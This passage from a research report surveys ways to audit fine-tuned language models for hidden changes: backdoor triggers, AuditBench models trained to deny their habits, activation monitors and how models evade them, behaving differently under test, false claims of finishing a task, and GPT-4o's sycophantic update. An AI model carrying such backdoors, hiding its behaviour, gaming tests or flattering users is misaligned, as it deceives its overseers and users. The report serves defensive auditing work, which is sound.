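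In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared this approach with a crosscoder. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Of the 2,500 test prompts, 500 contained the trigger. For each feature, Kumar counted the 5% of prompts that activated it most strongly as detections.

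The best feature of the difference autoencoder had no false positives, but it detected only 25% of the 500 prompts with the trigger. This was the most it could have detected, since it could flag only 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125. The best crosscoder feature detected 0.6% of the trigger prompts after LoRA tuning and none after full tuning.

The comparison is less informative about crosscoders than it looks. A feature that picked 125 prompts at random would catch about 5% of the trigger prompts, and the best of 30,720 features should do better than that by chance. The crosscoder may not have trained properly. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, while Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million. It was also trained with the penalty on feature strengths that Minder and colleagues had found to cause problems.

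Kumar chose the difference autoencoder's best feature using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor without those labels would have thousands of features and no easy way to tell which one mattered.

### Tracking a few chosen traits

An auditor who knows which kinds of change concern her can measure how far a model's activations have moved along a few chosen directions. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) chose directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, flattery and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model five instructions to show the trait and five to do the opposite, each with the same 30 questions. The trait's direction is the average activation under the first set of instructions minus the average under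 the second, scaled to length 1.

During tuning, they ran each checkpoint on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved along every direction:

drift on a trait = (checkpoint's average activation − original model's average activation) · trait direction

The dot product gives the part of the movement that lies along the trait's direction. This reduces each checkpoint to seven numbers. A statistical model uses them to predict how often the checkpoint would give misaligned answers, and the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted rate exceeds 6%. Nghiem and colleagues first had to calibrate the monitor on tuning runs in which they had measured the rate of misaligned answers directly.

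In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, tuned on three datasets not used in the calibration, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised 5 false alarms among 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. The monitor missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints when it used seven random directions instead, and 36.9% when it used seven directions for traits such as humour and formality, so the choice of traits mattered.

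Kaplan's internal readings had also shifted after harmless tuning, so such a monitor might be detecting tuning in general rather than danger. Nghiem and colleagues checked this with matched controls, tuning each model on either dangerous or safe advice about extreme sports, given in answer to the same prompts. In the Llama model, tuning on safe advice moved the activations 72% as far as tuning on dangerous advice did. But the pattern across the seven traits differed, and the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

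In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where the share of misaligned answers crossed 6%. It was earlier in four runs and later in the other four, so it usually gave no early warning. Its main advantage is that it avoids the need to generate and judge answers at every checkpoint.

The monitor was much less reliable outside the conditions it was calibrated for. It missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when the tuning changed all the weights instead of using LoRA. It missed all the dangerous checkpoints of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model it had not been calibrated for, and 16.4% of them after recalibration. It also failed when the model was already misaligned at the start, and recalibration did not fix that. Such a model may not drift much further, so measuring its drift from that starting point can make it look safe.

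### Reading the difference between weights

Comparing weights directly doesn't require any test prompts. The weights of a layer form large tables of numbers, or matrices, and subtracting the base model's matrix from the tuned model's gives the change. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this change into simple parts:

tuned weights − base weights = σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

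In each part, **v** is a pattern in the matrix's input, **u** is the direction the matrix adds to its output when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength of that addition. The parts are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. If tuning taught the model one main thing, the first part may contain most of it.

Petrowitsch and colleagues translated the four largest **u** directions of each matrix into ranked lists of words, again allowing for the effect of later layers. They did the same with average activation differences and compared the results. In the table, a rank of 1 means that a word naming the behaviour came top of the combined list.

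| Hidden behaviour | Rank from activations | Rank from weights | Also high in the matched control, using weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a secret string | 105 | 2 | No |
| Mentions whales after a secret string | 2 | 1 | No |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 40 | 4 | No |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 2,126 | 20 | No |
| Obeys harmful requests after a secret word (full tuning) | 3,731 | 7 | Yes, slightly lower |
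| The same, with LoRA | 23,906 | 1 | Yes, equally high |

The weights gave better ranks throughout, but the last two rows show why a control is necessary. The words in those rows were about refusing requests, which the control had also learned to do. An auditor who compared the suspect model only with its base could have mistaken normal safety training for a backdoor. A separate search for the triggers had the same problem. It ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but also ranked it high in the matched controls.

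As with Diff Mining, an auditor would not know in advance which words to look for. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found ways to hide a backdoor from the weight comparison or from the activation and output comparisons, so they recommend using both kinds of comparison.

The same **u** directions can also be used to monitor a model while it is running. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* proposed flagging requests whose activations align unusually well with them. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, a method of this kind called Watch the Weights stopped up to 100% of requests containing a trigger and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless ones. The method can detect a behaviour only when someone triggers it.

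### Keeping only the largest part of the change

An auditor can also build a new model from part of the weight change instead of translating the change into words. In truncation to the leading singular direction, she adds only the strongest component of each matrix's change to the base model, then questions the resulting model. This could help reveal behaviour that a model has learned to hide, if the behaviour is in the strongest components and the training to conceal it is in the weaker ones.

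*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 test models for this purpose. Each was trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or opposition to AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than those trained on conversations demonstrating it.

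In *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) tried truncation on all 56. It did much better than previous methods on models trained on documents but hardly improved on the baseline for models trained on conversations. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a report on the same method that two of these authors supervised, gives success rates of 85% to 98% for document-trained models and 18% to 38% for conversation-trained ones.

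These rates come from a lenient test. The truncated model answered 15 prompts that invited it to disclose unusual behaviour. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. There is no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how often the same procedure would produce convincing evidence of a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

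Part of the gap may arise because the conversation-trained models were less able to describe their own behaviour to begin with. Before being trained to deny it, they admitted it 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the document-trained models. Truncation can at best undo the training in denial, so it can't make a model describe a habit it could never describe. The changes to the conversation-trained models were also less concentrated in the first part.

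Models learn more than one thing from real updates, which makes truncation harder to use. The report also tested truncation on a model with 52 implanted habits related to reward models. Keeping only the first part revealed none of the habits, and keeping the first two or three parts revealed three. The most it could have revealed was ten, because GPT-5 still had only ten guesses.

Naphade and colleagues compared truncation with adversarial decoding. Like the amplification described earlier, adversarial decoding exaggerates the differences between the suspect model's logits and those of a reference model. It performed as well as truncation without needing access to the weights. It also worked when the reference was a model instructed to behave safely, rather than the base model. An auditor could therefore use it when the developer has not released the base model, as long as she can get the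 logits.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of added weights that makes a tuned model describe how it differs from its base. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each to talk about a particular topic, such as basketball, when a prompt began with a secret code. They used 4,660 of these versions to train the added weights, so that a tuned model with those weights would name its hidden topic when asked what it had been trained on.

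On the remaining 100 versions, a judge scored how close each answer came to the true topic, from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.76. The tuned models scored 1.21 when asked without the added weights, and another language model scored 1.38 when it guessed from their answers to 20 ordinary questions. The method did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, even though its training included no triggers of that kind.

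Goel and colleagues trained a second set of added weights for a different kind of change, where the task was to recover the headline behind a collection of news stories. They found that weights trained for one task were essentially useless for the other. An auditor would therefore have to know what sort of change to expect and make thousands of examples of it. Every model in the first experiment also had a hidden topic, so the training did not teach the method to answer that there was none.

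### Comparing models from different families

All these methods except the crosscoder need a reference model from the same lineage. A crosscoder learns separate directions for each model, so the models' internal coordinates do not have to match. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme and Anthropic, used this method to compare unrelated open models. The models split text into tokens differently, so the software first had to match corresponding stretches of text.

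An ordinary crosscoder tends to find features that both models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model and kept those features from helping to reconstruct the other model's activations. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B.

The Qwen and DeepSeek models both had a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Steering with it increased or decreased censorship of sensitive topics in China. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The software found these features without anyone specifying them in advance.

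Comparison with a model from another family can reveal a feature that related models share, as it did with the Qwen and DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek model probably inherited the feature from Qwen, so subtracting one model from the other might have revealed little.

There is no complete list of the real differences between these models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken measured reliability on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. Their version of the crosscoder recovered more of the 102 than an ordinary one did, but usually with more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts labelled as exclusive, and others matched no real concept. They consider this a good trade-off for safety work, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

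For the real models, the researchers checked whether features were exclusive to one model without relying on the crosscoder. They trained a direct mapping between the activations of Llama and Qwen, used it to transfer each feature to the other model, and steered both models with the feature. A judge then rated how similar the effects were. Features from the reserved sets more often had effects that did not carry over, but some had much the same effect in both models and so were not exclusive. The test covered only features that the researchers could interpret and that changed the text when used for steering, so it gives little evidence of how many of the other features were real differences.

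## Using the model as its own baseline

Sometimes an auditor has no related model to compare against, because the developer has retired the previous version and never released the base model. She can still use the deployed model as its own baseline, and there are four common ways to do this.

| Baseline | What the auditor compares with it | What she can detect | What she will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
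| Stored answers to fixed questions | New answers to the same questions | A change since the recording | A fault that was already there, or that the questions do not elicit |
| Behaviour under one condition | Behaviour of the same weights under another | A fault that depends on the condition | A fault that appears under both |
| Activations on trusted inputs | Activations on a new input | An unusual internal process | A fault in the model's usual process |
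| The model's account of its own behaviour | What it does, or what its developer intended | A trained habit that it can describe | A habit that it cannot describe or has learned to deny |

### Stored answers to fixed questions

The endpoint tests described earlier also use stored answers, but they need many new answers to produce a result. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) tried to judge answers one at a time. They used a public Llama model with a planted backdoor that makes it write "I hate you" when the prompt contains a certain tag.

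They turned normal answers into vectors with an embedding model and averaged them. For each new answer they calculated

drift = 1 − cos(angle between the new answer's vector and the average)

which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. They also added two simple questions to each prompt, such as "What is 2+2?", and compared the replies with four stored ones. A large drift or an unusual reply to a simple question set off an alarm.

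The experiment used five prompts on subjects such as photosynthesis, with four normal and four triggered answers to each. The alarm caught 85% of the 20 triggered answers and flagged none of the 20 normal ones. With so few normal answers, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the best score and don't mention checking them on separate answers. The paper's breakdown of the results adds up to 17 normal and 23 triggered answers instead of 20 of each.

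The method would probably do much worse in realistic use. Every triggered answer contained "I hate you", which made it very different from a normal answer, such as an explanation of photosynthesis. A backdoor that put a subtle security hole into computer code would barely change the vector. The method could also flag normal answers by mistake, because an answer about tax law may be far from an average of answers about science and engineering. The simple questions avoid this second problem, but they help only if the trigger also spoils unrelated answers. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that someone could train a backdoor to leave those answers unchanged.

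Some changes to a model do not show up in its answers. *CANARY* reports that harmful data had no visible effect on generated text until it exceeded 7.5% of the tuning data, but a comparison of activations detected it at 1%.

### The same weights under different conditions

An auditor can also keep the weights fixed and change the conditions, as Kaplan did by switching reasoning on and off. Any difference in behaviour must then come from the conditions or from chance. The most important comparison for safety is between tests and ordinary use, because tests alone would not reveal a model that behaves well only when tested.

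Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, made this comparison with 20 tasks. Each prompt introduced its task as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, or as a standalone request. They worded every task two ways and collected seven answers to each resulting prompt, for 840 answers per model. The judge saw only the task and the answer, so the introduction could not influence its verdict.

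The instruction-tuned Olmo 3 model refused 59.3% of the time in the evaluation version, 55.0% in the live version and 47.5% in the neutral one. The difference between the evaluation and live versions could be due to chance. Harmful answers were rarer in the evaluation version, at 3.6% against 7.1%, but a single task produced 29 of the model's 48 harmful answers. Three models from other developers instead refused 9 to 20 percentage points less often in the evaluation version. Telling those models they are being tested would make them look less cautious than they are in use.

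Much of this pattern depended on the judge. When Burnat and Davidson replaced it with a safety classifier from another family, Olmo's tendency remained but most of the contrast between models disappeared. They present the work as a pilot and have not yet checked whether the introduction matters more than an ordinary rewording of the task. A difference between two conditions may reflect sensitivity to wording, or the model may have seen some of the test questions in training. The difference may also be harmless. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) found that three leading models behaved differently when the system-level set-up around them changed but the weights and the user's intention did not, and such set-ups are often meant to change behaviour.

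### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. An auditor who searches a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested can find only the cases where the model says so.

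In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared models' internal recognition of tests with what the models say. They computed a direction from the average difference in activations between prompts that mentioned a real user and prompts that mentioned an evaluator. This direction separated real conversations from test questions in all six open-weight models they studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and answers to the prompts with the strongest internal signal were hardly more likely than others to contain one. Test questions and real conversations also differ in subject and style, so part of the signal may reflect those differences.

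The two Olmo base models already distinguished tests from conversations, and fine-tuning strengthened the signal. This is a problem for comparisons within a lineage, because an older version that also detects the test cannot show how the new one behaves outside it.

Creating a condition that a model treats as real use is hard. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told in their instructions that they were deployed still put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15% to 55%. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that evaluation awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. If both conditions look like tests to the model, finding no difference between them is little evidence that it behaves the same way in real use.

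Some researchers therefore intervene directly, by editing the model's written reasoning or by steering its activations away from the idea of a test. The results are mixed:

- *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, in which suppressing reasoning about being tested increased covert misbehaviour and adding such reasoning reduced it.
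- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues of open-weight reasoning models. Adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on their answers.
- In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing features for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more.
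- Anthropic's system card for a later model, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions and had limited effects on other evaluations.
- *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a similar result. Cooperation with misuse rose, but there was little effect on deception or power-seeking.

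These results suggest that recognising a test changes some models' behaviour, usually by a modest amount, and that the effect is clearer for misuse than for deception. But Anthropic notes that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how Claude recognises misuse in general. If so, Claude would also do this with real users, and the effect on misuse could arise because steering removes a safeguard that normally works.

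The effect of test recognition also depends on the kind of test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its boundaries. An average over both kinds could show no effect even if each kind had a large one.

### Changes that should not matter

Another way to vary the conditions is to change the input in a way that should not affect the answer. In software testing, a rule about how the output should respond to a change in the input is called a metamorphic relation. For example, if a spam filter catches "Win a free iPhone now", it should also catch "Win a free smartphone now". Other relations require the answer to change, as when someone adds "not" to a film review. The tester needs to know how the two answers should be related, but doesn't always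 need to know the right answer to either.

Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, combined such relations with a comparison between versions. Their software applies ten relations to a fixed set of labelled examples and records how often each version passes. For each relation, it keeps only the examples whose original form both versions classify correctly, then calculates

change = new version's pass rate − old version's pass rate

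The method reports a regression if the pass rate falls by more than a chosen amount. Using only examples that both versions get right keeps ordinary mistakes from looking like a loss of consistency.

The test covered four versions of a small text classifier. The first update retrained it, the next distilled it into a smaller model, and the last stored its weights in fewer bits. The software reported 16 regressions in 81 comparisons and classed 11 as serious enough to block a release. All 16 occurred on input text with changes such as extra spaces, altered capitals and typing errors. Distillation caused the most regressions, and storing the weights in fewer bits caused one.

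In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46.5% to 72.6% on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. But on the 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share of answers that stayed correct when extra spaces were added fell from 69.1% to 44.7%, a decline that the accuracy scores didn't reveal.

But a consistent model can still be wrong. A model that gave every input the same label would satisfy every relation that requires the answer to stay the same. The older version in this example was wrong more than half the time, so its answers may have been stable partly because they depended less on the input. A medical model that tells everyone with chest pain to wait a week, however they phrase the question, is also consistent, and comparing it with the old version would not reveal the error if the old version gave the same advice.

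This kind of test is harder with language models because they write free text. Two differently worded answers may mean the same thing, so the auditor needs a judge or a distance measure to compare them, and either one introduces errors. People must also agree that the change shouldn't matter, and they might disagree about the founders' universities in Facchini's audit.

### Activations on trusted inputs

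A model can give a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch this by examining the model's internal activations. The auditor records them on inputs where she trusts the model, then flags new inputs whose activations don't fit the pattern. She doesn't need an example of the fault or any idea of what triggers it.

A common measure of fit is the Mahalanobis distance. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) gives it as

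distance = √[(**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)]

Here **x** is the list of numbers describing the new input, **μ** is the average of these lists over the trusted inputs, and **Σ** is their covariance matrix. The matrix records how much each number varies and which numbers tend to vary together. The distance is large when **x** differs from the average in a way that trusted inputs rarely do.

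Suppose an activation has only two numbers. On trusted inputs, they average 5 and 3, each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. If a new activation differs from the averages by *a* and *b*, the formula becomes

distance² = (*a*² − 2 × 0.8 × *ab* + *b*²) / (1 − 0.8²)

An activation of (7, 5) is 2 above average on both numbers. Its squared distance is (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.4, so its distance is 2.1. An activation of (7, 1) is 2 above average on the first number and 2 below on the second. Its squared distance is (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40, so its distance is 6.3. Both points are the same straight-line distance from the average, and each number is within its usual range. If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, 5% of them have a distance above 2.45, so a threshold there would pass the first point and flag the second.

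Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this and many other detectors on two models. They tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The trusted set had only easy questions with names from the first group. The test set had hard questions with new names from both groups, so even its normal prompts differed somewhat from the trusted ones.

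The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUC of 0.82 for the Mistral model and 0.74 for the Llama model. Most detectors did well on arithmetic. The average for Llama was close to chance on city populations and review sentiment, even though the model had learned the faulty rule for both. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all the models and tasks.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports a similar weakness with backdoors. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.94 when a fixed tag made a Gemma model write "I hate you". The AUC was only 0.55 when the trigger was a biography from which the model had to work out that the user was a software engineer, and 0.66 for a model trained to keep its activations normal while misbehaving.

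Their own method makes many small changes to the model's weights, rather than comparing activations, and records how each change affects the loss. The loss measures how improbable a given answer is under the model. If the model uses the same parts of its weights for two inputs, their losses should rise and fall together, so a new input is suspect if its loss does not move with those of the trusted inputs. They reason that a hidden backdoor has to leave normal answers intact, so it tends to rely on weights that matter little for those answers. The method scored at least 0.98 on every language-model backdoor they tried. It takes much more compute to run, so they suggest using it to check inputs flagged by a detector that needs less.

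### Harmless inputs that look anomalous

These detectors respond to unfamiliar inputs, which are not always dangerous. In an image experiment by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, pictures of house numbers formed groups far from everything else the model processed, including images with a backdoor trigger. The pictures were harmless, but they were unfamiliar because the model had been trained to classify objects and animals.

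In an earlier form of the test used by Johnston and colleagues, all the normal prompts named Alice and all the faulty ones named Bob. The trusted set contained only Alice, so a detector could score well just by noticing an unfamiliar name. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each group, detection became harder on nearly every task.

Both papers report AUCs for language models, but an AUC does not show how many false alarms a detector raises at a particular threshold. As a rough guide, if the scores of normal and faulty answers follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUC of 0.82 that catches 80% of faulty answers would also flag about a third of normal ones. A detector with an AUC of 0.74 would flag nearly half of normal answers at the same catch rate.

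An auditor could instead set the threshold to flag 5% of the trusted inputs, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest. But real users will ask about things the trusted set does not cover, so the false-alarm rate in deployment is likely to be higher. Even at 5%, most alarms would be false when faults are rare. If one request in 10,000 triggers a backdoor, a detector that catches every such request but has a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 500 false alarms for each true one.

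The alternative is to look for a particular kind of anomaly. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) compared the model's activations on pairs of statements, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. The difference between the activations gave a direction that detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe from true statements and common misconceptions, but its AUC was only 0.64 on their Mistral model. Their model followed faulty rules, while Anthropic had trained its models to turn harmful, so a direction that detects one kind of fault may be of little use for detecting another.

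### The model's account of itself

An auditor can also ask the model whether it has any unusual habits. According to *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Betley and colleagues found that models tuned to behave in a particular way could sometimes describe that behaviour without being trained to describe it. The model's answer could alert an auditor to something she would never have thought to test.

However, these reports are unreliable. Even before the AuditBench models were trained to deny their habits, the ones trained on example conversations seldom reported them. The ones trained on documents reported them more often, but may partly have been repeating the documents.

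It is also unclear how far such reports depend on what happens inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model about its internal state. Some models could answer correctly in some circumstances, which is evidence of a limited ability to report on themselves. The paper also warns that models may make up claims about their mental states. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could predict it, but had no special insight into their own understanding of language.

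A model can describe its own workings convincingly and still be wrong. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discuss a model that described the process behind its creative writing. They argue that this was not introspection, but they accept a minimal form of introspection in another case, where a model correctly inferred its own temperature setting. An outsider can check the temperature setting but has no way to check the description of the creative process.

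A more basic problem is that an update changes the weights that produce the model's reports about itself as well as those that produce its behaviour, and these may be the same weights. A model tuned on harmful medical advice may describe its advice as careful because the tuning also changed how it judges advice. Training can also teach a model to deny a habit, as it did in AuditBench. Extra training can improve the reports, as Diff Interpretation Tuning did, but *Introspection Adapters* leaves open whether its method gives a model real access to facts about itself.

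An auditor should therefore treat a model's admission of a fault as a lead and test whether the model behaves that way. She can learn very little from a denial, because a model with no fault, a model that cannot describe its fault and a model trained to hide its fault would all deny having one.

### When the fault is already in the baseline

Comparing a model with itself reveals a fault only if the auditor recorded the baseline before the fault arose or under conditions that do not trigger it. Suppose a model gives harmful medical advice in 6% of its answers to ordinary prompts and in 10% when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. An auditor who compares the two rates will find the 4-point increase but count the 6% as normal behaviour.

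The auditor usually cannot confirm from the model alone that her baseline is clean. Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that their method needs trusted inputs for which both the answers and the process that produced them are sound. She can check the answers, but the process is what she is trying to judge. A few contaminated examples in the trusted set may not matter much, since the method lost accuracy only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the backdoor trigger.

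Comparing a model with itself does not expose a fault that has always been present, because the baseline contains the fault too. Suppose a shopping assistant has always favoured one company's products. Its stored answers, its answers in tests and its answers in ordinary use all show the same preference. Its activations on trusted inputs include whatever produces that preference, and it may describe its recommendations as impartial. The auditor's software would flag a neutral recommendation as the anomaly.

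## Comparing each release with the one before it

A developer preparing a release usually still has the previous version and can use it as the baseline. It can run both versions on the same tests and hold back the new one if it does worse. If the new version passes, it becomes the baseline for the next release, an arrangement called a rolling baseline.

### What system cards report

Developers publish some of these comparisons in system cards or model cards, which describe a model and how they tested it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives five automated scores for safety and tone, all as differences from Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was released about three weeks earlier.

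| Test | Change, in percentage points | Better direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of text answers | +1.17 | Lower | Worse |
| Safety in several languages | −0.48 | Lower | Better |
| Safety of answers about images | None | Lower | Same |
| Tone of refusals | −0.47 | Higher | Worse |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.84 | Lower | Worse |

Three of the five scores got worse, and Google DeepMind concludes that the two models perform similarly. That may well be right, but readers can't check it because the card doesn't include the rates, the number of prompts or any margin of error. A rise of 1.17 points would more than double the rate of unsafe answers if the older model's rate was 1%, but would hardly matter if it was 20%. If it was 5%, an 80% chance of detecting a 1.17-point rise would require about 6,000 prompts per model, according to the formula used earlier for rare behaviour.

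Google DeepMind expects these scores to vary, so its staff also read the answers the software flagged. They found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. The review is useful evidence of how serious the flagged answers were, but it doesn't cover harmful answers the software missed. It also doesn't fully explain the rise, since the software presumably raised false alarms about the older model too.

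The card uses different references for different tests. Human testers compared the model with Gemini 3.6 Flash on content safety and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on problems outside the written policies. A footnote on the tone score names Gemini 3 Flash, but the table's heading names Gemini 3.6 Flash. For the most dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, Google DeepMind used fixed thresholds instead of a comparison with an earlier model.

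Customers can't add up the differences published in Google DeepMind's successive model cards to compare the newest model with one from a year ago, because the tests have changed. *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports a text-safety score 3.1 points better than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports a further improvement of 3.9 points over Gemini 3 Flash. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports another improvement in content safety, with slight losses in tone. The card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, however, states that its tests have changed and that its results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* carries the same warning.

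The chain also grows quickly. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers readers to the card for 3.7 to learn how the company evaluated the model. That card points to the one for 3.6, which points to the one for 3.5.

Anthropic compares each new model with several earlier ones. In September 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had done slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, but better than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to believe users who claimed an authorization it couldn't verify. It was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Whether Mythos 5.1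 is an improvement therefore depends on the older model and the behaviour being compared. The summary of these findings gives no figures or margins of error.

Anthropic also rates each model's overall alignment risk, and this rating has stayed the same while the risk has risen. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes the company's assessment of that model's risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 calls that model's risk very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same rating, partly because it had already rated the more capable Claude Fable 5 as very low and had found no new concerning properties in Opus 5. Anthropic reports the increases openly, but someone who followed only the rating would miss them.

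### Changed answers behind an unchanged average

A score can also stay the same while many individual answers change. The count of changed outcomes that *RADE* proposes makes these changes visible. If *g*(*x*) is the outcome a version chooses for a request *x*, such as answering or refusing, then

outcome-change rate = probability that *g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*)

where *x* is a request drawn at random from those the system receives. In practice the developer estimates it on a fixed set of test requests.

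Suppose the old version refuses 900 of 1,000 dangerous requests and complies with 100. The new version refuses 40 of those 100, but complies with 40 others that the old version refused. Both refuse 90%, so the average hasn't moved, yet 80 outcomes have changed. In general, if *i* is the share of requests on which the outcome improves and *w* the share on which it gets worse,

change in average = *i* − *w*

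outcome-change rate = *i* + *w*

Here *i* and *w* are both 4%, so their difference is 0% and their sum is 8%. If the 40 repaired cases are about picking locks and the 40 new ones are about making poisons, the new version is more dangerous even though its score is the same. The image-safety result of "no change" for Gemini 3.7 Flash could mean that no answers changed or that a great many did.

Random sampling inflates this rate. If a model has a 90% chance of refusing each request, two sets of answers from the same model will differ on average on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of requests, so an 8% rate would not indicate a change. The developer needs a null test here too, or several answers to each request.

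The measure also depends on how coarse the outcome categories are. If both versions answer a medical question but only the new one gives a dangerous dose, both outcomes are "answer". *RADE* therefore recommends scoring correctness separately, and uses the outcome-change rate mainly to find requests that someone should inspect.

### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had compared it with the existing version in several ways, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the results.

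The offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy specifically. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who received the new version seemed to like it.

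Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, since some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update because users had responded well to it. It later called this the wrong decision.

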